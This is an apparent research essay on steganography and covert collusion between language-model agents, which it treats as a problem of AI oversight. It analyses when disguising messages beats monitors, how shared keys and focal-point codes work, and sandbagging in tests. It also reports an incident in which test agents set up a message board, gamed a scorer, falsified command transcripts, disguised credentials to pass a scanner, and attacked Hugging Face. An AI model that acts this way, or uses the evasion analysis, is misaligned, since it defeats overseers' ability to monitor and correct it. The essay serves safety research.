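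Training may also reward concealment by accident. *Steganography in Large Language Models*, from 2024, reports that covert collusion can arise indirectly from optimisation pressure, both in reinforcement learning and in a version where the model learns from feedback in its prompt. The collusion could withstand both passive oversight and active countermeasures. The study uses the same two approaches as *Hidden in Plain Text*, so the two papers are not independent confirmations.

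This kind of pressure gives a model much less information than worked examples do. The reward depends on whether a task succeeded and perhaps on whether a monitor objected, so the model has to find the code itself. Karpov and colleagues' 4-bit result is probably a better guide to what such training would produce than MEC-LLM's 128 bits, although reinforcement learning on today's best models could go further.

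The gap between prompting and training also varies with the task. Schulz and colleagues found hidden reasoning much harder to train than hidden messages. A developer therefore can't estimate the effect of training by adding a standard amount to a prompted score. It would be more useful to ask what the model's training rewarded. If a monitor's verdict on visible text ever fed into the reward, the model's failure when prompted is weak evidence of safety. If it never did, and outsiders can't change the weights, the same failure is somewhat more reassuring.

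### Models that recognise the test

Both complaints are harder to assess if a model knows it is being tested, and the prompt usually makes this clear. A model that expects a high score to lead to restrictions might do badly on purpose (known as sandbagging), and its failure would look like inability. A cooperative model might instead treat the game as a harmless puzzle and work hard to hide something it would never think of hiding in real work. An overseer model that suspects a steganography test will also probably read more closely than it normally would.

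Fine-tuning can partly correct for sandbagging, because it trains the model towards the right output however the model interprets the situation. A check that takes less work is to compare the same model on easy and hard versions of the task. Tailor and colleagues gave all three of their decoders texts containing literal Base64 or hexadecimal strings, and each recovered at least 86 of 87 Base64 messages and 53 of 56 hexadecimal ones. That makes it unlikely that the decoders were holding back on every task when they failed on subtler patterns, but it can't rule out a model that holds back only where failure looks natural.

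## Whether deployed agents would hide messages at all: instructions, stakes and easier channels

In a hidden-message game, the encoder hides something because it is instructed to. A deployed agent would need a reason to keep a message from its overseer, and a reason to disguise it in ordinary text when it could use a channel nobody reads. Either reason may be missing, so someone can accept every score from the games and still expect covert text to be rare. In the three-factor formula, this dispute is about the attempt rate, which the games fix at 1.

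Motwani and colleagues argue that a badly specified objective can produce secret collusion without any intent to deceive. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, reports a finding that this can happen even between agents told not to collude. If so, how often deployed agents try to collude secretly depends on how often real tasks reward secrecy, and a game that tells agents to hide messages can't measure that.

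### The same dispute in economics

Economists have had a similar argument about their own experiments. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), Steven Levitt and John List asked whether the generosity people show in laboratory games carries over to markets. They wrote the utility that person $i$ gets from an action $a$ as

$$U_i(a,v,n,s) = M_i(a,v,n,s) + W_i(a,v),$$

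where $W$ is the material payoff and $M$ is the moral cost or benefit. The stakes $v$ affect both terms, while social norms $n$ and the scrutiny of other people $s$ affect only the moral one. In a laboratory the stakes are usually small and the experimenter is watching, so moral concerns weigh heavily. Outside it, the balance can shift towards money.

One of Levitt and List's examples came from List's work with sports-card dealers. In an experiment, dealers who received a higher price handed over better cards. In the marketplace, where they didn't know anyone was measuring, dealers with little prospect of repeat business mostly didn't. Levitt and List also stressed that the people who volunteer for experiments may differ from those who choose to trade in a particular market.

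Colin Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015) that many experiments are meant to establish general principles, so they need not resemble a particular market. He also reviewed studies that deliberately matched a laboratory task to a field setting and found that the laboratory and field results mostly agreed.

Levitt and List described how laboratory subjects may behave too well because they want to look decent in front of the experimenter. Hidden-message games have the opposite bias. The experimenter asks the model to hide the message, so an obedient model and a scheming one would both do it. The model also loses nothing if the overseer catches it.

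A game that only tests whether models can hide messages needs no realistic motive for doing so, but one is necessary if the game is meant to forecast what deployed agents will do. Camerer's review suggests that matching an experiment to the setting it is meant to predict is worth the effort. An experimenter could give agents a task in which secrecy helps them and let them choose among several channels.

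### Offering models a secret channel

Some experiments from 2026 partly test whether models would collude secretly without being told to, by offering them the option. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) put four agents into either a bluffing game or a game about sharing a renewable resource. They offered one agent a private channel to a partner of its choice, or a secret hint about strategy. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Refusing carried no penalty, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

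In the control condition, the researchers offered tools that every player could use on equal terms, and the same ten models accepted those 95–100% of the time too. This suggests that the models weren't drawn to secrecy in particular. They seem to take almost any tool they are offered, and a warning that the tool is unfair makes little difference. Of the two models that refused the unfair tools, Qwen2.5-72B never accepted them but always accepted the fair ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down both kinds.

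When the description left out the unfairness, both models that had refused the private channel began accepting it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 every time and Qwen2.5-72B 58% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted it under this neutral wording. The neutral wording is probably more realistic, because a deployed agent that finds an unmonitored channel is unlikely to be told that using it would be unfair.

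Zeng and Rudzicz also removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still accepted the private channel every time. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the channel fell to 68%, while the eight open models' behaviour didn't change. So the stated goal matters for some models and tools, but most of these models accepted them without it.

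*Colosseum* (2026) uses a similar test with agents that are supposed to cooperate. It gives them a secret channel and checks whether they collude without being prompted to. It measures the objective implied by an agent's behaviour separately from the one in its prompt, because the two can differ.

These offers test whether a model will accept secrecy when it takes no extra effort and carries no risk. The channel is already private, so the agents don't need to disguise their messages, and in Zeng and Rudzicz's games they keep the secret from rival players, not from an overseer who might punish them for it.

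### When disguise is worth the trouble

A rough calculation shows how narrow the conditions for disguise may be. It extends the earlier condition for secret collusion to pay, $G > d \times L$, to an agent that can write openly, disguise its message or stay silent. The agent now gains $G$ only if its partner understands the message. The partner always understands an open message but recovers a disguised one only with probability $r$. The overseer catches open messages with probability $d_o$ and disguised ones with probability $d_h$. Ignoring the extra effort, disguise beats writing openly if

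$$(d_o - d_h)L > (1-r)G,$$

and it beats saying nothing if

$$rG > d_h L.$$

With invented values of $r = 0.65$ and $d_h = 0.3$, and with the gain and the loss equal, disguise is the better choice only when the overseer would catch more than 65% of open messages. If nobody reads the open channel, $d_o$ is zero and disguise is never the better choice. If the loss from getting caught is ten times the value of the message, the agent does best to stay silent, so higher stakes don't always favour disguise.

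Disguising messages is therefore worthwhile when the overseer monitors open channels well but disguised ones poorly, and when the penalty is moderate compared with the gain.

### The message board of July 2026

The best field evidence so far comes from an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises and describe their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control models that may be untrustworthy.

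OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited in the prescribed way. Agents stuck with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a repository from which they all installed software. On the evening of July 8, one of them left a message there asking for ideas. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

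The agents were mainly trying to pass their tests. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how this scorer worked. An AI system sorted 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour by motive. It found that 97 were seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 were seeking task solutions or other agents' records, and 21 were trying to help their peers or the group. The categories overlap, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check them in detail.

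As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's setup included no such scorer, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers. They worked for days because they had inferred from a paper that one existed. Agents also behaved differently when they had less to lose. Those that believed they had already disqualified themselves often volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, and one reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero".

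Nobody had asked these agents to communicate, so the incident is better evidence about willingness than any game in which the prompt assigns the roles. But it doesn't provide a usable attempt rate. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that "tens of thousands" allows, 6% took part in the board, but many of the others may never have found it. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. A model's general disposition may matter less than whether it gets stuck and then finds others that are stuck too.

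There were other boards like it. On June 26, an agent found others leaving notes for one another in the same repository. Heavy traffic caused an outage on July 4, and two days later OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages. Agents in the new experiments were communicating again by July 8. Researchers told the investigators that the models had been improvising such boards since at least May, and Wijk and colleagues mention reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. One agent called the July repository a "covert mailbox", but only its location made it covert, since the messages were in readable, if cryptic, shorthand.

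### What the agents hid, and from whom

The agents made their messages easy to find. They began each one with the same two letters, and the investigators believe this was to put the messages at the top of the listing other agents saw. The calculation above would predict this for a channel that nobody seemed to be reading.

The investigators also examined whether the agents had actively concealed what they were doing. They found that the agents often reasoned about getting past OpenAI's and Hugging Face's automated security checks, but only rarely and weakly about evading people. In the clearest cases of misleading people, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious uploads.

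The table separates the kinds of behaviour that could be mistaken for hidden messages.

| What agents did | How often | What it concealed |
|---|---|---|
| Sent files as pieces of encoded text | 5,855 files in about 1.05 million entries | Nothing, in most cases |
| Signed messages cryptographically | 429 messages from 19 agents | Nothing; signatures proved who had written a message |
| Falsified the record of their own commands | At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts | What the agent had actually run, though only in small tests |
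| Gave malicious uploads innocent descriptions | A few known cases | The purpose of the upload |
| Altered their chain of thought | No evidence found | – |

Pieces of encoded files made up about 87% of the entries on the board. Each entry could hold only a short piece of text, so the agents usually compressed a file, converted it to text characters with Base64 and split it up. The investigators decoded 4,489 of these files. An overseer that looked for encoded strings would have raised hundreds of thousands of alarms, nearly all of them about ordinary file transfer. The decoded files included 28 in a format used for encrypted data, but encryption makes data unreadable without hiding that it is there.

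After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began cryptographically signing their messages so that others could check who had written them. Agents that could set this up within hours could presumably also have encrypted their conversation, but they mostly left it readable.

The agents were much more secretive about anything they expected the scorer to check. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Some also warned newcomers not to look at the worked-out answers, so that the answers would never appear in the newcomers' records. Yet the agents seemed uninterested in altering their chain of thought, even though a scorer with full access to the transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about who reads their chains of thought because OpenAI tries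 to avoid training on them. If so, agents from a developer that does penalise bad reasoning might behave differently, as the models that Skaf and colleagues trained against a monitor did.

One small episode suggests how the agents might have behaved if someone had been checking the board. When an automated scanner rejected a file because it contained a secret credential, the agent immediately planned to disguise the credential so that the file would get through. The agents turned to disguise when writing openly stopped working. The board's openness is therefore little comfort, because automatically scanning such channels, the obvious response, would also give agents a reason to start hiding what they write.

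### What the investigation could have missed

A hidden channel could have existed alongside the open one. OpenAI selected most of the transcripts by searching for both the name of the known board and the two letters that marked its messages. It had found an earlier, smaller set by searching for signs of the intrusion. Agents that took no part in the attack and communicated only in disguised ways would have appeared in neither set.

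The investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and traced 99 of them to an agent in their transcripts. This shows that their transcripts covered nearly all the agents that used the board, but it doesn't show whether agents also used a channel the investigators didn't know about.

The part of the repository that held the board also contained about 18.8 million other entries without the two-letter marker. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined these and concluded that they didn't look like intentional communication. Over 90% of the entries in a random sample were related to cheating on hacking tasks. A separate search of the transcripts found several other places where agents had exchanged messages or files, though these seemed to account for a small minority of the traffic.

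The check makes a second large board of readable messages unlikely. It is much weaker evidence against steganography, because a well-disguised message wouldn't look like intentional communication. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of that model, so it was helping to oversee copies of itself, as in untrusted monitoring. The investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them.

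The raw chains of thought are better evidence. Agents wrote freely in them about cheating, using stolen credentials and falsifying records, so an agent deliberately composing disguised messages would probably have mentioned that too. This argument covers only the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators had, and it would fail for a code that a model could use without planning it in words.

The setting also limits what we can learn from the incident about customer deployments. About 95% of the agents were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally restrict its use for hacking. The tasks involved breaking into software, and many were impossible. One researcher also noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with others in some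 cases. An ordinary business is unlikely to reproduce all of these conditions, but its agents do get impossible tasks and often share storage that nobody reads. An open channel of this kind therefore seems a more immediate risk than a disguised one.

### Collusion in plain view

Agents can also collude through messages that everyone is free to read. In an experiment by Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, a team of models tried to make another model believe a false rumour using only true statements. The team selected and arranged real social media posts about events such as the 2014 siege in Sydney, and a set of accounts published them as if they were independent. Every post $e$ in the collection $\mathcal{E}$ had to be true, but together they had to make the false story $H_f$ more believable than the real one $H_r$:

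$$P(H_f \mid \mathcal{E}) > P(H_r \mid \mathcal{E}).$$

On average, the eight commercial target models adopted the false story 74.4% of the time, and the six open ones did so 70.6% of the time. Rates for individual models ranged from 42.4% for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 91.5% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. In tests on one event, the full team succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a single model doing all the work.

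A hidden-message game would not detect this kind of collusion, because the posts contain no secret for a decoder to recover. An overseer asked whether they hide a message could truthfully answer no. Paraphrasing the posts would probably not help much either, because the effect depends on their content and order.

Hu and colleagues say their attack needs no covert communication. That is true of the posts, but the colluding models still have to plan together, and in the experiment they do so out of the target's sight. An overseer that could read their planning would find the aim stated openly. The researchers also assigned the models their roles, so the experiment shows that models can collude in this way but doesn't show that they would choose to.

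*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) builds on this work and tests a monitor that checks whether at least one accurate post makes the conclusion necessarily true, rather than searching for hidden content. Many sound conclusions that rest on several pieces of evidence would presumably fail this strict standard.

Colluding agents may also have to find each other before they can plan anything. In *Who Else Is In?*, Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) gave two agents a hidden objective and had them try to identify each other in public while working on an ordinary task. Some models managed this without guidance on how to signal, through exchanges that fitted the task. Monitors set to raise few false alarms often failed to flag these exchanges. A partner can act on an exchange like this even when it is too ambiguous for an overseer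 to call collusion.

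## How sender and receiver come to share a code

A model gains nothing by hiding a message unless the receiver can work out how to read it. Most games include the code in both prompts. Deployed agents would have to get a code another way, and an overseer may be able to get it the same way.

### From a supplied scheme to no agreement

Experimenters give the most help when they describe a complete scheme to both sides, as Tailor and colleagues did and as Zolkowski and colleagues did in the easier version of their game. They give less help when they provide both sides with a secret key, such as a random string, or let them talk in private beforehand and invent a method themselves. Two copies of one model that never talk still have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so they tend to have the same habits. Two different models with no agreement share only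 what both happen to have learned about the world.

Hidden messages are much harder for an overseer to read when the sender and receiver share a secret key than when they share only an encoding scheme. Motwani and colleagues contrast a codebook that the models invent in context, which people can easily decode, with a one-time pad, a random key that both sides know and use only once. If the sender shifts each letter by a random amount set by the key, every message of the same length fits the result equally well. An overseer that correctly guesses the method still sees only gibberish, so it can't confirm the guess.

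The table shows where each kind of sharing could come from in the three real settings.

| What the two sides share | Agents working together | Monitored chain of thought | Untrusted monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplied scheme | Only if someone plants one | Only if someone trains one in | Only if someone plants one |
| A secret key | Any file that both can read and the monitor can't | Not needed | Material that both models see and an auditor doesn't |
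| A private meeting | Possible through storage that nobody watches | Not needed | Possible if the two models can exchange notes |
| Identical weights | Common | Always | Common, since the monitor is often a copy |
| No agreement | Agents from different developers | Does not arise | A monitor from another developer |

Games that supply a scheme are therefore most relevant to cases where an attacker plants one. Agents that work together may get the equivalent of a key or a private meeting without anyone intending it. The Wikipedia paragraph in Motwani and colleagues' main game worked somewhat like a key, because the overseer never saw it. The agents on the July message board exchanged messages for days, so they had ample opportunity to agree on a code.

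In untrusted monitoring, the developer has more control. It decides whether the monitor is a copy of the watched model and whether the two can leave each other notes. If it blocks the notes, the two models can rely only on their weights or general knowledge.

### Codes that both sides would guess

Two sides that can't talk may still settle on the same code if one choice stands out to both. The economist Thomas Schelling described such choices, now called focal points, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two couldn't communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. Each person picked what they expected the other to pick, knowing that the other was reasoning the same way. Spelling a message in the first letters of sentences is probably a focal point among codes, because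 so many people have seen it done and so many models have been trained on examples of it.

Suppose that the sender uses code $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the receiver, who can try only one code, tries it with probability $q_i$. If they choose independently, they match with probability

$$\sum_i p_i q_i.$$

Sharing weights helps two copies of a model agree on a code only if the model strongly prefers one. If the copies independently choose the same favourite code 90% of the time, they match at least 81% of the time. If they spread their choices evenly over ten codes, they match only 10% of the time. Motwani and colleagues measured how often copies agree without coordinating, and found that GPT-4 and its copy chose the same simple code 56% of the time.

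But a receiver usually has the text in front of it. It can try one code after another and stop when a readable message appears. If it tries every code in a set $S$, and applies each correctly, its chance of success is

$$\sum_{i \in S} p_i,$$

which can be close to 1 even when the sender is unpredictable. Blind agreement may therefore greatly understate how often two models could understand each other. An overseer can try the same codes, though.

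### Fifty messages hidden in images

In October 2026, Bryan Chan, James Chua and two colleagues in the Singapore AI Safety Fellowship tested what models can do without an agreed scheme, using images instead of text. They gave Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, 50 short messages in 15 languages to hide, without telling it how. Clubic's *Une IA d'Anthropic cache un message dans les étoiles* reports that the model had to hide each message in an ordinary-looking image without writing it out anywhere.

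A separate session of Fable then received a screenshot of each image, but not the code that drew it. It had to decide whether the image held a message and, if so, recover it. It recovered 39 of the 50 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered 44 of the same 50, and when the researchers had Astra make 50 images, Fable recovered 42 of those messages.

Fable usually represented each letter by the height of an object, with taller objects for letters later in the alphabet. It used this method in 33 images, and 23 of its images showed a city at night in which each building was a letter and each group of buildings a word. For a French message, it added a walkway between two towers as a hyphen and sloping roofs as accents. Astra used Morse code most often, in 18 images, and sometimes spelled messages with the first letters of names shown in the picture. According to the Austrian newspaper Heute, neither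 model invented a new encoding method.

The receivers seem to have worked by measuring and testing. The second Fable session wrote short programs to measure the objects in an image and looked for a single rule that explained the measurements. In a picture of stars above a lake, it found that every star's vertical coordinate was a multiple of five, and from there it recovered an English sentence.

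The scores also show that the receiver didn't need to favour the sender's code. Astra never used height when it had the same instructions as Fable. Yet it missed only six of Fable's images, so it must have read at least 27 of the 33 that used height. The sender only needed a method that a capable reader would recognise, not a focal point in Schelling's strict sense, where both sides make the same choice.

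### What an overseer with the same instruction would find

The receivers in this study had no key, scheme or private conversation with the sender, so an overseer given the same screenshots, tools and instruction would be in the same position. Astra recovered 44 of the 50 messages, which can be read as the score of such an overseer. If Fable were sending to its copy while Astra watched, at most six of the 50 messages could reach the copy without Astra recovering them too. The copy recovered 78% of the messages, but the rate of covert communication would be no more than 12%.

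Although the prompt told the receivers to assume nothing, they knew that an image might contain a message. A deployed overseer wouldn't normally be told to consider that. Clubic cites a Gizmodo report that Fable and Astra found the sentence in the stars only after being asked very leading questions. The researchers also had trouble spotting the messages. An overseer asked only whether an image is appropriate would probably let nearly all of the messages through.

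The researchers explicitly told the models to hide messages or look for them, so, as Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026) notes, the results don't show that models have begun to communicate secretly on their own. A deployed receiver would also lack the instruction to look for a message, and a sender could supply it only through some earlier contact.

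If a developer did tell its overseer to search every image, false alarms might be manageable for messages of this length. Building heights are very unlikely to spell out a full Russian sentence by accident. Tailor and colleagues ran a related check on text by pairing 1,500 texts with messages that those texts didn't contain. The six procedures they had added for reading unprescribed patterns found no matches. Their program was given the message to look for, so its task was easier than an overseer's, but the result suggests that long matches rarely arise by chance. A secret key would remove this protection, because even the right method would no longer give the overseer a readable sentence.

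The overseer could also monitor the receiver instead of the image. Chan and colleagues point out that the decoding is obvious to anyone who monitors the model's tool calls, since a model asked to comment on a landscape has little reason to write a program that measures the stars in it. Converting every image to a screenshot is a weaker defence, because it destroyed most of the colour codes but generally left messages coded by height intact.

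One incident during the July attack on Hugging Face looked similar but didn't require two sides to share a code, because the same agent encoded and decoded the data. According to Clubic's account of OpenAI's technical report, the agent converted a server's response into an image and then decoded the image to obtain storage credentials.

### Why end-to-end recovery hides which side failed

The Fable copy failed to recover 11 messages. Fable had encoded at least five of these in a way that another model could read, since Astra recovered five more messages than the copy did.

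Tailor and colleagues' 7,200 texts allow a similar but more detailed comparison. The table shows how many messages each model failed to decode from its own texts but Tailor and colleagues' program could reconstruct, 168 in total.

| Model | Recovered | Not recovered | Message verifiably present but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2,140 | 260 | 62 (24% of those not recovered) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,411 | 989 | 80 (8%) |
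| GPT-5.4-mini | 1,270 | 1,130 | 26 (2%) |

The percentages are minimums, because the program could check only the patterns it knew. They suggest that a better reader would have raised Gemini's score noticeably. GPT-5.4-mini had more trouble as a writer, at least under the every-other-sentence rule. A developer who saw only the two recovery rates wouldn't know this. They also couldn't tell whether a defence that lowered the score had removed the messages or just made them harder to read. If the messages were still there, a later model might recover them from the same texts.

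The share of texts found to contain a message also depends heavily on the search procedures. The original procedures, which checked for the prescribed codes, found a message in 49.4% of GPT-5.4-mini's texts and 42.8% of Gemini's. After the researchers added procedures for patterns they had noticed in the texts, Gemini's share rose to 71.0% and GPT-5.4-mini's to only 49.8%. Under the binary rule, Gemini recovered 331 of the messages in its 400 texts. The original program found no literal binary in any of those texts, so an overseer that knew the official rule and searched for it literally would have found nothing.

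A successful recovery can be just as ambiguous. When Tailor and colleagues replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was clearly reading the text. But when they changed a single character, it returned the original message in 44 of 58 cases. It seems to have read roughly what was there and then corrected it to a likely phrase. The exceptions fit this explanation. For example, Gemini returned the edited message when "virtual care here" became "virtual case here", perhaps because the new phrase also made sense.

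Sender and receiver therefore shared both a code and a sense of what people usually say, which the receiver used to repair mistakes. Agents passing on an ordinary instruction would have the same help. But if the message were a password or an account number, the receiver couldn't tell which character was wrong, so a recovery rate measured on everyday phrases would overestimate how often such messages are recovered.

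### Whether identical weights act as a shared secret

Copies of a model might understand each other in ways that outsiders can't. The most striking evidence comes from 158 texts, nearly all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, that hid a message in the lengths of their words. Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. From 162 texts that used the first letters of words in a similar way, Gemini recovered 158 messages and the other two models recovered one each.

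Identical habits would explain this gap, but so would greater skill, since the other two models couldn't extract the symbols from word-length texts even with instructions. GPT-5.4-mini also ran at low reasoning effort, which left it less room to try different codes. Low effort can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Haiku 4.5 had a large reasoning allowance and did worse.

The prompt may have widened the gap. Every decoder read that "another instance of yourself" had hidden the message, even when a different model had. Tailor and colleagues found that this wording did no harm when the text followed the rule explicitly. But a decoder that has to guess the pattern might reasonably look for the one it would have used itself, which would mislead Claude Haiku 4.5 when it reads Gemini's text.

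To separate shared habits from skill, an experimenter needs both models to write and both to read. Let $r_{ij}$ be the share of model $i$'s messages that model $j$ recovers. The advantage of copies is then

$$A = \frac{(r_{11} + r_{22}) - (r_{12} + r_{21})}{2}.$$

If one model is a better reader in general, it raises one term in each bracket and the effect cancels out. The same is true of a better writer. This assumes that skill adds a fixed amount to the score, which can't be exactly right when scores are near 0 or 100%, but the method is still much better than comparing readers on one model's texts.

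Tailor and colleagues report results for all four pairings of sender and receiver, using texts in which the program could verify the prescribed encoding. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 41 of 45 messages from its own texts, and GPT-5.4-mini recovered 43 from the same texts. GPT-5.4-mini recovered all 27 messages from its own texts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 26 of them. On average, the models' advantage in reading their own texts was about −0.4 percentage points, or practically none, as we should expect when sender and receiver rely only on the prescribed rule.

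The image study is a better test because the models had no rule. The two cross-model scores add up to 86 out of 100, and Fable read 39 of its own 50 images, so copies would have an overall advantage only if Astra could read at least 48 of its own. Heute reports that the models sometimes read each other's images better than their own. Fifty images are too few to rule out a small advantage for copies, but the results show no sign of a large one. The same calculation is impossible for Gemini's unprescribed patterns because the other two models wrote almost no texts of that kind.

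Weights could become a better secret if training gave a model habits that nobody else would guess. A model fine-tuned on unusual material might strongly prefer one obscure word, and its copies could use that word as a key without discussing it. This would keep the secret from outsiders but not necessarily from the developer, who can run a third copy and ask it to read the text. This check works only if the third copy has seen the same relevant material as the receiver and honestly reports what it finds.

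### When one result can stand in for the other

A developer may have results for copies of one model but plan to deploy agents from several companies, or the reverse. If both sides know an explicit code that any capable model can apply, results from one kind of pair largely apply to the other. The same seems true of familiar codes that a reader can find by trial and error, provided the readers are about equally capable and have the same tools. The image study supports this for two leading models, but it might not hold for a weaker one.

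When the written rule leaves part of the code open, one receiver's results don't reliably predict another's. Gemini's recovery rate on the word-length texts was 99%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's on the same texts was less than 1%. A developer also can't treat the result for a copy of the sender as a safe upper limit, because Astra read Fable's images better than Fable's own copy did.

If a copy of a model will serve as its untrusted monitor, the developer should therefore test that copy as the receiver, then give the same texts to the model that would audit the pair. If both can read the hidden messages, the code doesn't hide them from the auditor. If only the copy can, the developer still has to find out whether the auditor doesn't know the code or knows it but lacks the skill to use it, since instructions or a short program could fix a lack of skill.

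## How much must be said, and in how much text

Two models that share a code may still be unable to convey enough information with it. Hidden-message games usually involve hiding a few bits or a brief phrase in a single short text. Deployed agents might need to convey less than that or far more, and they write much more text in which to hide it.

### How many bits coordination takes

The size of the payload depends on what the sender and receiver both already know. If both know of $N$ equally likely options, naming one takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Choosing between two known plans takes one bit, and pointing to one of 1,000 files they can both see takes about ten. Payloads become large when the sender has to explain something new, such as a plan the receiver hasn't thought of.

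In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, Shportko (2026) describes a scheme in which a model rewrote each sentence to suggest one of eight colours, encoding three bits per sentence. Shportko estimates that the scheme carries about 39 bits per kilobyte of text, or 14 after another model has paraphrased it. The table uses these rates to convert four payloads into lengths of text, assuming six characters per word and, for the plan, compression to one bit per character.

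| What the sender conveys | Payload | Text needed | Text needed if paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two known plans to follow | 1 bit | One sentence | One sentence |
| Which of 1,000 known files to use | 10 bits | 40 words | 120 words |
| An encryption key | 128 bits | 550 words | 1,500 words |
| A new plan of 200 words | 1,200 bits | 5,100 words | 14,000 words |

An agent that works for days easily writes 14,000 words, so even a plan might fit in its text. But the estimates assume efficient error correction, and the longest messages that Shportko tested carried 18 bits in six sentences. The receiver identified 95.7% of the colours. If errors were independent and the sender didn't correct for them, about 77% of six-sentence messages would arrive without errors, compared with 15% of 128-bit keys.

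### Success falls as the payload grows

*Scales of AI Covert Communication*, an MIT course project by Ding, Engels and Yang, measured this decline directly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash played every role. The sender had to hide a number in a summary of *Moby Dick*, while another copy of the model proposed hiding methods and revised them after feedback. One-bit messages succeeded 91% of the time, and the success rate fell steadily as messages got longer.

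Some of this fall would occur even if the model's skill stayed the same, because every bit has to be right. A model that gets each bit right 91% of the time, independently, gets four bits right 69% of the time and eight bits 47% of the time. Guessing gets one bit right half the time, so 91% is less impressive than it looks. The pair also had little incentive to avoid detection, since they could earn up to ten points for the task and lost only one if the overseer flagged the text.

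Ding and colleagues suggest that models could build longer messages by using a one-bit scheme repeatedly. If each bit has a 91% chance of arriving correctly, a 24-bit message would arrive intact about 10% of the time. Sending every bit three times and taking the majority would raise this to 57%, but the sender would need 72 summaries, each giving the overseer a chance to notice.

These calculations may be too pessimistic, because real errors often cluster. When Tailor and colleagues asked for a message in the first letters of successive sentences, GPT-5.4-mini placed 78.2% of the letters correctly on average. If its errors had been independent, it would have completed fewer than 9% of ten-letter messages. But it completed 210 of 400 messages of up to 20 characters, so its mistakes were evidently concentrated in some of the texts.

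The length of the answer can also limit the payload, regardless of the model's skill. Hiding $L$ letters, one in every other sentence, takes at least $2L-1$ sentences, so 20 letters need 39. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's answers were too short for this rule, as were 90 of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 28 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. An agent that writes long reports might pass the same test without being any better at hiding messages.

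A yes-or-no signal can require more than one bit if it is rare. Suppose an agent is waiting for a signal to act, one text in 1,000 carries it, and the agent reads each text correctly 91% of the time. The agent would see about 90 false signals for every real one. To cut false signals to one in 10,000 texts, the sender would need a pattern that rare in ordinary text, which takes more than 13 bits.

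An untrusted monitor colluding with the model it checks has an easier task than an agent waiting for a rare cue. The monitor needs to look for a signal only when a piece of work seems suspicious, and a false signal in harmless work makes no difference, because the monitor would have approved that work anyway. A game with a one-bit message is therefore better evidence about untrusted monitoring than about agents that wait for a rare cue.

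### The square-root law

More text gives the sender more places to hide a message, but it also gives the overseer more evidence. Ker and colleagues (2008) studied this trade-off for images in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*. They argued that, under the right conditions, the amount a sender can safely hide in one cover (the image or text that carries the message) grows with the square root of the cover's size. Earlier results had shown that capacity also grows more slowly than the number of covers, so splitting a message across many texts doesn't avoid this limit.

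Take again the model that writes "large" a quarter of the time and "big" otherwise, and suppose that a text contains $n$ places where either word would fit. By chance alone, the number of times "large" appears varies with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{n \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43\sqrt{n}.$$

If the hidden message adds $m$ uses of "large", an overseer that counts the word sees its total rise by about $m / (0.43\sqrt{n})$ standard deviations. To keep the risk of detection from rising as $n$ grows, the sender can increase $m$ no faster than $\sqrt{n}$.

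With 100 places, the standard deviation is about 4.3, so four extra uses of "large" are easy to miss. At the same rate, a text with 10,000 places would contain 400 extra uses, more than nine standard deviations above normal. The sender can safely add only about 40. A text 100 times longer can therefore carry only about ten times the payload, or about a tenth as much per word.

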